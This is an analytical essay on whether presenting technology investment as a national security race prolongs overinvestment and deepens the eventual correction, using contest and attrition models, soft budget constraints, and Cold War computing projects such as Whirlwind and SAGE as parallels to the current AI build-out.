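# National security framing and overinvestment in strategic technologies, from Cold War computing to AI

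## What the claim says and how past episodes can test it

American companies' spending on data centres and chips for artificial intelligence (AI) is on track to become the largest investment boom in United States history, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Boom or Bubble?*, published in November 2026. Many who defend the spending describe it as a race against China. Some critics answer that this description keeps money flowing into projects that will not repay it, and that it will make the eventual fall worse. The experts whom the Council consulted think it is too early to say whether a fall is coming.

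National security framing means presenting investment in a technology as necessary to keep a rival state from gaining power, and not only as a commercial choice. The term covers both real and imagined threats. Governments have argued for technology in this way since the early Cold War, when the United States paid for air-defence computers, missiles and a Moon landing to counter the Soviet Union. It also subsidised synthetic fuel after Arab oil exporters stopped selling to it in 1973. In the 1980s, Western governments started their own computing programmes in response to a Japanese plan for a new generation of computers.

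An arms race is a narrower kind of contest, in which each side spends more because the other does, so that relative position matters more than absolute gain. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects to the label for AI because it considers AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity, from which many countries can gain at once. It argues that leading companies' competition for market share is close to zero-sum, and that commentators mistakenly treat states as if they were in the same kind of contest.

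Framing can also produce some of its own evidence. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and online publics in the United States and China discussed a model that the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released in January 2025. They describe a loop in which people use claims about a race to justify spending, restrictions and new institutions, then cite the results as proof of the race. For example, Nvidia designed a weaker chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls, DeepSeek trained a strong model on it, and American officials took that success as grounds for more controls. The study analyses what people wrote and said, so it cannot measure how much the loop changed spending.

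### Two claims that writers often run together

One claim is that national security framing prolongs overinvestment, so that spending continues after the case for it has weakened. The other is that the framing worsens the correction, meaning the fall in spending, prices, jobs or research funding that follows when people lower their expectations.

The Internet Governance Project's *The Coming AI Bust* (2025) comes close to the first claim when it argues that public policy "amplifies the bubble". It blames both those who think a few states are racing to dominate the world through AI and those who want the state to regulate AI as a threat to humanity, because in its view both push towards concentration. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research body critical of the large technology companies, discussed a more specific version in *Crash, Bailout, or Breakthrough?*, an episode of the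 podcast National Security Law Today that covered the use of national security narratives to justify unchecked expansion.

Support for the second claim is more scattered. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, suggests that investors may be counting on a rescue. If no law or contract promises one, their belief amounts to an implicit guarantee, which encourages people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. But Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, takes his precedent from the 2008 bank bailouts, and his argument does not depend on China. Security framing would matter to it only by making a rescue seem more likely. The political scientist Graham Allison ties the correction more closely to rivalry. In an article for *Foreign Policy*, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *哈佛大学教授：美国正在豪赌AI，但要是赌输了怎么办？* (2026) ("Harvard professor: America is betting heavily on AI, but what if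 it loses?"), he warns that a failed bet would upset American defence investment plans and damage confidence in American power, on top of the financial losses.

Security spending might also soften a downturn. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) raises the possibility that AI companies would pursue defence contracts if the bubble burst, because government spending is reliable when civilian demand is not.

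Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose a defence ministry learns that a rocket programme no longer has a military use, but pays for it for six more years and then winds down the contracts slowly while the engineers find civilian work. The framing has prolonged the spending, but the correction is mild. Suppose instead that the ministry cancels the programme within months, after a decade of alarm has drawn much of the country's engineering workforce into it, with the ministry as the only customer. There is hardly any delay, but the cancellation does great damage in the towns where the engineers live. There is still reason to expect the two effects to occur together, because a longer boom usually leaves more capacity and more debt to unwind.

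Both claims also need a baseline, because booms collapse even without a foreign rival. The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed, writing in Fortune (2026), calls American railways the most instructive parallel to AI. The network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and Ahamed places the episode in a recurring pattern of overinvestment, bubble and crash. A delay and a crash in a security-framed boom are therefore weak evidence for either claim unless the delay is longer, or the crash worse, than in a comparable boom justified on commercial grounds alone.

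### What counts as too much

Overinvestment is spending whose expected returns, including any real security benefit, are below its cost. An investor and a society can judge the same project differently by this test, because the investor counts only the income it will bring in.

Take a plant that makes a substitute for an imported material. It costs *C* to build and run, and will earn *R* from ordinary sales. An investor builds it only if *R* is greater than *C*. A government should add two further items. One is *S*, the value of spillovers, which are benefits that research or production brings to firms and people who did not pay for it. The other is insurance. If the chance of an embargo during the plant's life is *p*, and the plant's output would then spare the country a loss of *L*, the insurance is worth *pL*. For society the plant is worth having when

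*R* + *S* + *pL* > *C*.

Suppose the plant costs $1 billion, earns $700 million and has no spillovers, so the investor loses $300 million. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance of an embargo that would cost the country $5 billion, and that the plant would prevent that loss. The plant's value as insurance is then $500 million, which brings its total value to $1.2 billion. The country should want it built, though no private firm would build it unaided. If the chance of an embargo is only 2 per cent, the insurance is worth $100 million and the plant is overinvestment whether or not the insurance is counted. The country breaks even at 6 per cent. Two officials who agree about the engineering can therefore disagree about whether the plant is worth building because they estimate the chance of an embargo differently, and anyone who profits from the plant has a motive to argue that the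 chance is high.

This sum uses expectations at the time of the decision, so the lack of a later embargo does not show that the plant was a mistake. A plant that passes this test may still be a poor purchase if a stockpile would give the same protection for less.

Some writers go further and defend spending that fails even the wider test. In *Bubbles in Society*, Gisler and Sornette (2008) propose a "pro-bubble" hypothesis that collective over-enthusiasm lets people take risks that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule out, and that a few of those risks lead to major innovations. They draw on earlier work about infrastructure booms in which most investors lost their money but businesses and consumers kept a usable network. The Internet Governance Project similarly expects surplus data centres to lower prices for users and cause losses for some owners.

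Investors' losses are not the same as waste, but the hypothesis is hard to refute because almost any large project leaves something useful behind. A fair account would also include what the money and the engineers would otherwise have produced. West (2026) raised this issue with a US Senate committee in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, arguing that AI is drawing capital away from other productive sectors, including manufacturing.

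### Three kinds of episode

A bubble, in the broad sense, is a rise in asset prices or spending sustained by expectations that the likely returns do not justify. Economists usually reserve the word for prices. In *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007), the physicist Didier Sornette extended it to cases where excessive public or political expectations produce "unreasonable investment and efforts". He and colleagues later called these cases social bubbles. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) adds that the term is not meant as a value judgement. The broader meaning is useful here because several of the best-known security-driven programmes never had a share price, but it also makes it easy to group quite different events under one name.

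In a stock-market bubble, investors buy because they expect prices to rise further. Shareholders and lenders bear the losses first, and the correction appears in published prices within days.

A public programme that outlives its purpose, by contrast, is funded from a budget and has no daily market price. A legislature or ministry must decide to correct it, and employees, contractors and university laboratories feel the effects first. Gisler and Sornette count these groups' commitment as part of the investment, because careers as well as money go into such projects.

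Private booms that the state encourages have features of both. Companies and their backers put up most of the capital, while the government lowers their risk with land, loans, purchases or favourable rules. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* gives the example of the nineteenth-century transcontinental railway, whose private companies the United States government supported with land grants and long-term loans. The Human Genome Project, an effort to sequence human DNA that ended in 2003, mixed the two kinds differently. Gisler, Sornette and Woodard (2010), in *Exuberant innovation*, describe a public project racing several private ones while biotechnology shares went through their own bubble. They conclude that governments can use such enthusiasm to draw private money into long-term research. Their evidence is the consensus that the project's results will take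 decades to exploit, but that would also be true of an investment made too early.

The AI build-out belongs mainly with the private booms that governments encouraged. Findings about purely public programmes may apply to it only partly, because shareholders and lenders can withdraw their money when a ministry would not.

### Four questions for every episode

Comparing such different episodes requires asking the same questions about each. The first are who paid, and how much they paid relative to the size of the economy. Dollar totals from different decades are misleading because prices and national income have both grown. By Ahamed's figures, railway construction took an average of about 2.5 per cent of American GDP through the 1870s and 1880s. A halt to spending on that scale can pull down a whole economy, whereas a programme costing a hundredth as much can fail without most people noticing.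 Knowing who paid shows who stood to lose and who had the power to stop the spending.

The next question is whether the threat was as described. Threat inflation means overstating a rival's capability or intentions, by mistake or for advantage. A fair test separates what officials could have known at the time from what archives showed later. It should also allow for the possibility that the threat was real but the project did nothing to meet it. With AI, it is also difficult to say who is racing whom. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, identifies one race between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers.

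The third matter is the delay between clear evidence that the case for spending had weakened and the actual cutback. Hindsight can distort the starting date. An official review, a missed target or a collapse in the price of a competing product is a better marker than the first sceptical article. The Internet Governance Project declared in October 2025 that AI investment was "at or near a peak" and that leading companies were seeing diminishing returns from new models. Thirteen months later Liu and Widder, who are critical of talk of an AI race, wrote of rapid advances in model capability, and the largest American cloud companies had nearly doubled their planned spending. October 2025 would therefore have been too early a starting date. Low early returns are also weak evidence that the case for spending has weakened. War on the Rocks' *Thinking the Thinkable on an AI Market Correction* (2025)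 reports the economist Jason Furman's suggestion that AI may follow a "J-curve", in which adoption lowers productivity at first and raises it later.

The last question is how the correction affected jobs, finance and research. The effects on each can differ, and the technology itself usually survives. According to Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025), if the market for military drones burst, investment in development would drop, but armies would keep using drones and engineers would keep improving them, though more slowly. In a briefing for the Economic Policy Institute, the economist Josh Bivens separates the effect of falling share prices on household spending from the direct loss of orders for equipment and construction, and adds that fragile financing could make the damage worse. West estimates that a sell-off erasing $1 trillion of market value could cut consumer spending by about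 $35 billion. Cancelling a public programme with no shareholders has no such effect, though it may do more harm to research.

### What a handful of cases cannot settle

The episodes are few, and historians know them because they were large and ended memorably. If a government began a programme out of fear of a rival, saw that the fear was misplaced and quietly stopped, hardly anyone has written about it. A list of famous cases will therefore tend to include long delays and painful endings, whatever effect framing has. The literature on social bubbles has the same weakness. Sornette used his five original examples, which run from British railway shares in the 1840s to the internet boom that peaked in 2000, to illustrate a hypothesis he already held.

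No one can rerun an episode without the rivalry. Booms with no foreign enemy are useful comparisons, but they also differ from the security-driven ones in technology, period and source of money. Even for Apollo, the American Moon programme, the importance of the rivalry is disputed. Gisler and Sornette argue that other factors mattered at least as much as the Cold War, and point out that Kennedy proposed a joint mission with the Soviet Union in September 1963. His proposal shows that he had other aims, but not that Congress would have paid for a Moon landing with no Soviet programme to beat.

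Security framing may also accompany overinvestment without causing it. Officials tend to use security arguments when a technology is uncertain and a rival really is strong, and either condition could delay a cutback by itself. Promoters may also adopt these arguments because their project is failing. The order of events therefore matters, because framing that appears only after the commercial case has collapsed cannot have caused the original boom, though it may have prolonged it.

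Applying lessons from past episodes to AI adds a further risk, because the analogies may mislead. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and other analogies could do the same. A synthetic-fuel plant makes a product with a known use and a published price, so its owners can tell fairly soon whether it is profitable. Companies are still working out what AI is good for, so an investor who sees poor returns this year has much less evidence for judging whether the investment will pay off.

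## Why rivalry might cause too much investment and late cutbacks

Economists and political scientists have proposed several explanations of how rivalry could cause late cutbacks and painful corrections. Much of this work began with other subjects, such as lobbying, patents and socialist factories. The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens once there is evidence against a project, so the historical record can support some more than others.

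### Spending to beat a rival

Economists call it a contest when several parties spend money to win one prize and the losers do not get their money back. In the standard version, which Gordon Tullock published in 1980, each party's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends 30 against a rival's 10 has a 75 per cent chance.

Let the prize be worth *V*, and let two rivals spend *G*₁ and *G*₂. The first rival can expect to gain

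*V* × *G*₁/(*G*₁ + *G*₂) − *G*₁.

The first rival will raise its spending, *G*₁, until one more unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings. If the prize is worth *V* and the other rival spends *G*₂, this happens when *V* × *G*₂/(*G*₁ + *G*₂)² = 1. Identical rivals spend the same amount, so each spends *V*/4. Corchón derives the general result for *n* identical rivals in *The theory of contests*. In the simplest case, each spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*².

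If the prize is worth 100, two rivals spend 25 each, or 50 in all, while six spend about 14 each, or about 83 in all. The two rivals have even chances, just as they would if each had spent 1. Corchón points out that identical contenders would all be better off with no contest. But neither rival can safely hold back, because the best choice against an opponent who spends only 1 is to spend 9 and win nine times out of ten.

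Security framing raises *V*, the value rivals place on the prize. Suppose a technology offers a commercial prize of 100, and officials on both sides come to believe that the winner will also gain a military advantage worth 60. The two rivals will then spend 80 between them instead of 50. If the military advantage is imaginary, they have spent 80 competing for something worth 100. Two rivals will spend more than the prize is really worth only if they value it at more than twice its true worth, but with six rivals, an overestimate of just over 20 per cent is enough.

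The extra prize also means that rivals cut their spending by a smaller proportion after bad commercial news. Suppose the commercial prize turns out to be worth 40, not 100. In a purely commercial contest, the two rivals cut their spending from 50 to 20. If they still believe in the military advantage, they cut it from 80 to 50, which is as much as they would have spent in a purely commercial contest for the original prize of 100.

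These calculations assume that every unit of effort costs the same. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that contestants then spend the same share of the prize, whatever its size. If each further unit of effort costs more than the last, the share rises with the prize, and contestants can spend more than all the prizes are worth. Rising costs seem likely in a technology race, where rivals bid for the same few engineers and suppliers.

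The length of the race also affects how much rivals might spend. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies contests with a series of rounds. Expected spending is always below the value of the prize, but its upper limit approaches that value as the minimum number of rounds grows. Actual spending may be well below the limit.

The Tullock contest does not fully fit the usual picture of an arms race, in which one side's alarm pushes up the other's spending. Suppose two rivals each value the prize at 100 and spend 25, and then one comes to value it at 200. By Corchón's formula for unequal rivals, the alarmed side raises its spending to about 44, while the other cuts its spending to about 22 because it now has less chance of winning. The other side would spend more only if it also came to think the prize was larger, which could happen if each government read the other's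 budget as evidence of what the technology is worth. The loop that Liu and Widder describe could work in this way.

Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the formula implies. Linster, Slate and Waller, in *Consolidation of the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, used laboratory contests to study research spending by defence contractors. Students in groups of three competed for shares of a prize, with real money at stake. On average, a group spent 57.3 units in one session and 42.9 in another, against predictions of 58.9 and 46.8. But the students knew exactly what the prize was worth, whereas people dispute its worth in arguments about strategic technology.

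### Patent races and AI races

Contest spending is wasteful if it only decides who gets an existing prize. Research also creates something, and economists have studied that case through patent races. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays at the start, and spending more makes an early finish more likely. The first firm to finish takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of being first is its share of the combined rate of progress, much as in a Tullock contest. Baye and Hoppe (2003) later wrote about this connection in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

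When more firms enter, each spends less but the invention arrives sooner. Loury identifies two sources of waste. Each firm ignores how its spending lowers the others' chances of winning, so it spends more than would maximise their joint profit. Too many firms also enter, because a newcomer considers its own chance of winning but not how much it reduces everyone else's. These conclusions exclude any public benefit beyond what the winner earns. If that benefit is large, a race may bring spending closer to the right level.

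Recent models of AI competition add a shared risk of catastrophe. They address speed and safety rather than budgets, so they bear on overinvestment indirectly. In standard investment theory, a firm facing an uncertain and irreversible project often gains by waiting to learn more. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a two-player race in which the loser gets almost nothing, so waiting has little value. If the technology escapes control, both players suffer regardless of who deployed it, so this harm does not affect the comparison between moving first and moving second. Under some conditions, both players deploy even though the expected risk-adjusted return is negative.

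*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less pessimistic result for two states that can either race or pause. Racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly level and fear a rival's lead more than a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both states prefer to pause. Tan instead finds that a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which players deploy too early. The results differ partly because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating. In both models, racing becomes less attractive if the loser keeps more of the benefit. Talk of national survival makes racing more attractive, since it implies that the loser will keep nothing.

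In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much of the haste comes from competition. In an illustrative calibration, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the difference in the incentive to hurry. But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the simulated companies would put half their computing power into research, and attributed to the contest whatever the other incentives in the model could not explain. If real companies hurry because of overconfidence or pressure from investors, Gan's estimate of the effect of rivalry would include those effects too.

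### Waiting for the other side to give up

In a Tullock contest, rivals choose their spending once, so the model cannot show how long they would persist with a disappointing project. Game theorists study that question with the war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced. Each side pays a cost for every year it stays in, and the side that stays longer wins the prize.

Suppose each side pays 10 a year to compete for a prize worth 100. Staying in for another year is worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 10 per cent chance of quitting that year. When the sides are evenly matched and unsure of each other, each quits at about that rate, so the chance that one of them quits is about 20 per cent a year. On average, the struggle lasts five years and the two sides together spend 100, the whole value of the prize. If both sides come to believe the prize is worth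 200, even if the technology has not improved, each quits at half the rate and the struggle lasts ten years on average.

In theory, this is the most direct way a claimed security prize can make rivals delay cutbacks longer. It applies only where each side believes that the last to quit will gain something. If both learn that the technology does not work, neither has a reason to outlast the other.

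### Finishing what nobody should have started

A project can continue despite bad news even without a rival. The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that socialist firms paid little attention to profit because they expected the state to cover their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint, meaning the expectation that a failing project or firm will get more money instead of closing. Economists have since extended the idea, which Maskin, Kornai and Roland (2003) reviewed in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*.

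Early explanations for why funders continue bad projects were mostly political, such as a government's wish to avoid unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can do the same. Suppose a lender spends 10 to start a project, then discovers that it is a bad one that needs another 10 and will return 12. The first 10 is already spent, so the lender gains 2 by finishing the project, even though it loses 8 overall.

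A claimed security value makes this worse. Suppose the bad project will return only 6. A lender who looks at income alone stops, because finishing costs a further 10. If officials add a security value of 5, finishing appears to be worth 11 and the project goes ahead. If that value is real, they are right to finish, though they would not have started the project had they known its full cost. If it is imaginary, they have spent 10 to get 6 and raised the total loss from 10 to 14.

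The larger cost comes from the projects this expectation attracts. Promoters often know more than lenders about whether a project is any good, and they may gain in salary or reputation from completing a poor one. A believable threat of cancellation would keep promoters of poor projects away. Suppose good projects cost 10 and return 15, while bad ones cost 20 in total and return 12. A lender that backs ten good projects and five bad ones makes 50 on the good ones and loses 40 on the bad. It keeps lending because it is still 10 ahead, but it would have made 50 if no one had proposed the bad projects.

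Dividing the money among several lenders can restore the threat to cut off funding. In the model, a bank that has run out of capital must persuade a second bank to pay for completion. The first bank will have to share the proceeds, so it puts less work into supervising the project, and the finished project is worth less. If its value falls from 12 to 9, nobody will lend the further 10 needed to finish it. The promoter can foresee this, and so does not start the project.

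Dewatripont and Maskin add that a single funder finds it even harder to stop if it tries to maximise the benefit to society rather than its own profit. This fits a defence ministry that counts jobs, skills and national strength as reasons to finish a project. It fits a private boom with many lenders less well, unless they expect a government rescue, as some may now expect for AI.

In their model, divided lending also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off. With large lenders, capable entrepreneurs can choose slow but very profitable projects, and the gains may more than cover the losses on bad ones. A policy of patient funding may therefore be worthwhile overall, even if it leads to late cutbacks.

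### Contracts, districts and votes

Cancelling a public programme takes votes, and the people who lose from it usually care more than those who gain. A programme with a budget of a billion dollars a year costs each American about three dollars. Few voters would notice that saving, but a town would notice losing two thousand jobs at its plant.

In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), the economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll examined this problem in six American programmes that aimed to bring new technology into commercial use: a supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the Space Shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. They judged that only the satellite programme had met its aims and been worth the effort, yet the government ended it. The solar programme made good progress before the government cut it back for political reasons. They considered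 the other four failures.

One explanation is that legislators favour programmes that benefit them before the next election. Early research employs few people and attracts little support. Building a prototype or a large plant brings contracts to particular places, so politicians have a reason to start building before researchers have settled the technical questions. Once construction starts, the contractors and their workers defend it. President Carter began trying to cancel the Clinch River reactor in 1977, but Congress kept funding it until 1983 while its estimated cost rose.

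Research should often fail, and one good result can make up for several failures, so one success in six is not a bad record in itself. The cuts are more troubling, because the government withdrew money from the two more promising programmes while it kept funding weaker ones. However, the sample is small and includes no privately funded projects for comparison.

The six cases also show that lock-in does not depend on a foreign enemy. Some of the programmes had foreign rivals, such as the British-French and Soviet supersonic airliners, but the incentives to protect contracts were domestic. Security framing could strengthen those incentives by giving legislators a respectable reason to vote for a local plant. Security concerns can also lead politicians to oppose a programme. Carter opposed Clinch River partly because he feared that trade in plutonium fuel would help more countries build nuclear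 weapons.

### Threats that outsiders cannot check

All these mechanisms depend on people's beliefs about the prize or the danger. As with the plant that insured a country against an embargo, an exaggerated threat can make a bad purchase look good.

In an open market, someone who doubts a forecast can usually examine the product or look at sales. Secrecy removes many of these checks. The agency that collects information about a foreign programme may also want money to counter it, and it can choose which findings to release. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that the United States government's control of intelligence, and public deference to the president on foreign policy, helped weak claims for invading Iraq survive debate. A legislature judging a secret weapons programme faces similar difficulties.

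Secrecy can hide a project's failure as well as a rival's weakness. If test results are classified, competing engineers cannot point out that a system does not work. Officials also risk more by dismissing a threat than by exaggerating it. Dismissing a threat that proves real may end an official's career, but an official who exaggerates one can say, if nothing happens, that the programme deterred the enemy.

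More openness does not always calm a race. States hide strengths as well as weaknesses, so secrecy can also lead a rival to spend too little. Theorists of AI competition disagree about the effect of secrecy. According to Roussel and colleagues, competitors in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman may take greater risks when they know too much about each other's progress. Gan cites a newer model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

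### Why the spending may be right, and may soften a fall

There are equally good reasons to expect too little investment in security. Protection against attack is a public good, because defending one resident also defends neighbours who have not paid. Suppose a shield costs 20 and is worth 3 to each of ten firms. Together they would gain 30, but no firm will pay 20 for a benefit of 3, and each would prefer the others to buy it. If the state taxes each firm 2 and builds the shield, every firm is better off by 1.

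Allied states have the same problem, as the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966. Linster and colleagues found support for this argument in the experiments on defence research. When two of the three players benefited more from each other's spending, total spending fell by about 25 per cent. An alliance could therefore spend less than its members' security requires, even while it competes with an enemy.

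Spillovers are another reason for public funding. Gilbert's survey of competition and research reports that studies find research and development returns more to society than to the firms that pay for it. Spillovers can therefore make a race worthwhile that would otherwise be wasteful. In the contest between two rivals for a prize of 100, the 50 they spend is a loss if the prize would have existed anyway, but society still gains if their work also gives outsiders benefits worth 60. The social bubble hypothesis goes further, holding that over-enthusiasm is itself a way to get such work done.

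However, an average return does not show whether the next billion is well spent. Spillovers are also a stronger reason to subsidize research than to subsidize building many copies of a plant, and they would justify a subsidy even without a rival. Security framing may even reduce spillovers, because classified results cannot spread freely.

A government may also be a steadier customer than private buyers. Suppose an industry sells 80 units a year to private buyers and 20 to the government. If private demand halves, sales fall from 100 to 60. If the government instead buys 60 and private buyers 40, the same halving reduces sales only to 80. Workers keep their jobs for longer and lenders suffer fewer defaults. A government can also increase its orders during a slump, when idle engineers and factories cost it less.

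Government demand can soften a crash only if the government's reasons for buying are separate from investors' reasons. A ministry that needs a fixed number of radios each year will keep ordering them after shares in radio companies collapse, but one that joined a boom because it expected the technology to transform war may lose confidence at the same time as investors. Chatham House's suggestion that AI companies would turn to defence contracts after a crash therefore depends on defence ministries having separate reasons to buy. Even when government demand softens a crash, it keeps people and equipment in an industry that may need to shrink.

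### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms lead to different expectations about when spending will fall and who will suffer.

| Mechanism | Delay after the case weakens | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contest spending | Prompt but partial cuts while both sides still believe in a security prize | Sharp if both sides stop believing in it at the same time |
| War of attrition | Longer when the claimed prize is larger; ends when one side quits | Sudden, and the winner can stop racing too |
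| Soft budget constraint | Longest where one funder has already paid most of the cost | Late and larger, because more bad projects have started |
| Political lock-in | Long once construction contracts are in place; research loses money first | Worst in the places that depended on the contracts |
| Threat inflation and secrecy | Lasts until outsiders see the evidence | Abrupt if a disclosure changes many minds at once |
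| Security as a public good | None beyond what the real threat justifies | Gradual if the threat fades gradually |
| Spillovers | Continued research may be justified after production is not | Milder, because skills and knowledge have other uses |
| Steady state demand | Longer, as a result of deliberate support | Milder for jobs and lenders, but spare capacity lasts longer |

The timing of a cutback can help distinguish these explanations. If spending falls soon after a rival withdraws or a feared weapon proves not to exist, the money was probably meant to beat the rival or counter the supposed threat. If spending continues after such news and falls only when a legislature changes hands or a contract ends, domestic politics or a soft budget constraint is a better explanation. If spending falls soon after bad test results while the rival is as strong as ever, that would be evidence against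 the claim that security framing prolongs spending.

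## Cold War computing: air defence, missile guidance and chips, 1949 to 1965

During the 1950s the American government paid for about three-quarters of the country's work on computers, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). The Cold War was the main reason. The largest computer project of the time, an air-defence network called SAGE, lost much of its purpose while contractors were still building it, but the computer industry never had a lasting bust.

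### A flight simulator becomes an air-defence computer

SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, a computer that began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator for the US Navy. Jay Forrester, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), decided in 1946 to build a general-purpose digital machine that could work in real time, keeping up with events as they happened. He had planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1947 he expected the computer alone to cost almost $3 million, and by 1949 it was taking nearly 65 per cent of the Office of Naval Research's budget for mathematics. The Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's funding in 1951 from $1.15 million a year to $250,000.

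Fear of Soviet bombers saved the project. In September 1949 an American aircraft collected radioactive dust which showed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, about three years earlier than American intelligence had expected. The Soviets also had aircraft that could reach the United States over the Arctic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's own history, George Valley, an MIT physicist, visited a radar station, found it using equipment left over from the Second World War, and was soon chairing an Air Force committee on air defence. The Air Force founded the laboratory with MIT to work on the problem.

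The committee worked out that a bomber could fly high for most of its journey and then drop below the radars' view for the last tenth. The remedy was to place many radars close together and send their reports to a central computer. Valley telephoned computer manufacturers, who dismissed him as a crackpot. Then a colleague told him about Whirlwind, a computer on his own campus. In September 1950 a radar at a nearby airfield sent its signals down a telephone line to Whirlwind, and a passing aircraft appeared on the computer's screen. The Air Force became Whirlwind's main sponsor.

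Official estimates of the Soviet bomb had been too relaxed, so Valley did not need to exaggerate the danger. But in the mid-1950s, American intelligence greatly overestimated how many long-range bombers the Soviet Union would build. The case for the work was also partly economic. When MIT's president was reluctant to take on another military laboratory, the Air Force's chief scientist told him that it would stimulate the electronics industry in whichever state hosted it.

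The Air Force was more willing than the Navy to pay for Whirlwind because it had a different use for the machine. Its rescue of the project does not fit Dewatripont and Maskin's argument that several funders impose more discipline than one. Given what Whirlwind led to, a prompt cutback in 1951 would probably have been a mistake.

### How SAGE worked and who profited

When a radar detected an aircraft, it automatically sent a report by telephone line to a direction centre, a four-storey building with two large computers, one of them on standby. The working computer combined reports from many radars to track the aircraft, and operators picked out targets on their screens with a light-sensing gun. The centre alerted air bases, headquarters and missile batteries, and exchanged data with neighbouring centres. It then assigned fighters and kept sending them the target's latest position until they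 reached it. Afterwards it reported the result to headquarters, and missile batteries could fire at bombers that had got past the fighters.

In the first full exercises, in the winter of 1955 to 1956, the Air Force sent 50 aircraft to attack Boston and 62 interceptors to defend it. Only 24 of the interceptors succeeded. By 1957 the success rate was close to 100 per cent as long as the number of interceptions stayed within the system's capacity, which a large Soviet raid might have exceeded.

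The National Research Council puts the cost of deploying SAGE at between $8 billion and $12 billion. The total was equal to between 1 and 2 per cent of American GDP in 1964, and the spending was spread over about a decade. Railway building took a larger share of GDP than that in every year of the 1870s and 1880s, so even an abrupt end to SAGE could not have pulled down the economy.

International Business Machines (IBM) won the contract for the computers over Remington Rand and Raytheon, which Forrester's team had also considered. It built 56 machines, earned more than $500 million, and had 7,000 to 8,000 people on the project at its peak. Over the 1950s, more than half of IBM's revenue from electronic data processing came from Air Force contracts, according to Noble, in *IBM Research Center*. Some of that money was for work on the B-52 bomber.

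IBM also gained technology that it could sell to others. Whirlwind's original memory used storage tubes that failed about every two hours. In 1953 Forrester's group replaced them with magnetic cores, small magnetic rings that each stored one bit, and the average time between failures rose to two weeks. IBM released the first non-military computer with core memory in 1955, and cores remained the standard computer memory until the early 1970s. IBM also drew on SAGE for SABRE, the reservation system it developed with American Airlines.

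SAGE's programmers also spread the knowledge to other businesses. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, took on much of SAGE's software and then spun off the work as the System Development Corporation. By 1963 the new company had trained more than 10,000 people, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. It did not try to stop them, because it saw training programmers for the country as part of its role.

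### Missiles overtake the bomber defences

In October 1957 the Soviet Union used an intercontinental missile to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. SAGE could not defend against such a missile because it was designed to guide weapons towards aircraft. Even so, the first direction centre, in New Jersey, began operating on 1 July 1958, nearly nine months after the launch, and the Air Force kept opening centres until 1963. The National Research Council considers SAGE to have been outdated by that year. Some sites stayed in service until 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, while the National Research Council says centres operated into the mid-1980s.

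The case for SAGE probably weakened some time after Sputnik, which showed that the Soviet Union could build a long-range missile, but not that it had many. Lotfi (2022), in *The Stock Market and the Space Age*, recounts that photographs from spy planes had convinced President Eisenhower that talk of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour was exaggerated. He kept the photographs secret to protect the flights, so the public could not check the claim. If Soviet missiles were still scarce, bombers remained a serious danger for some years. SAGE deployment continued for more than five years after Sputnik and operation for about 25, but these periods are probably too long as measures of how long the system continued after the case for it weakened.

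Ordinary sunk costs also help to explain the delay. By October 1957 the Air Force had paid for the research and much of the software, and IBM had held production contracts for more than three years. The remaining centres only had to be worth the cost of finishing them. An open centre was worth keeping if watching for bombers justified its running costs. SAGE therefore only modestly supports the claim that security framing delays cutbacks. A security purpose made the project possible, but a half-finished civilian network might have continued after similar bad news for the same reasons.

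### The government buys the first chips

The armed forces' electronic equipment also kept breaking down, and computers made this problem worse. A 1952 study found that faulty vacuum tubes kept 60 per cent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were more reliable, but designers used so many components that the connections between them became a common point of failure. An integrated circuit, or chip, avoids many of those connections by forming several components in one piece of semiconductor.

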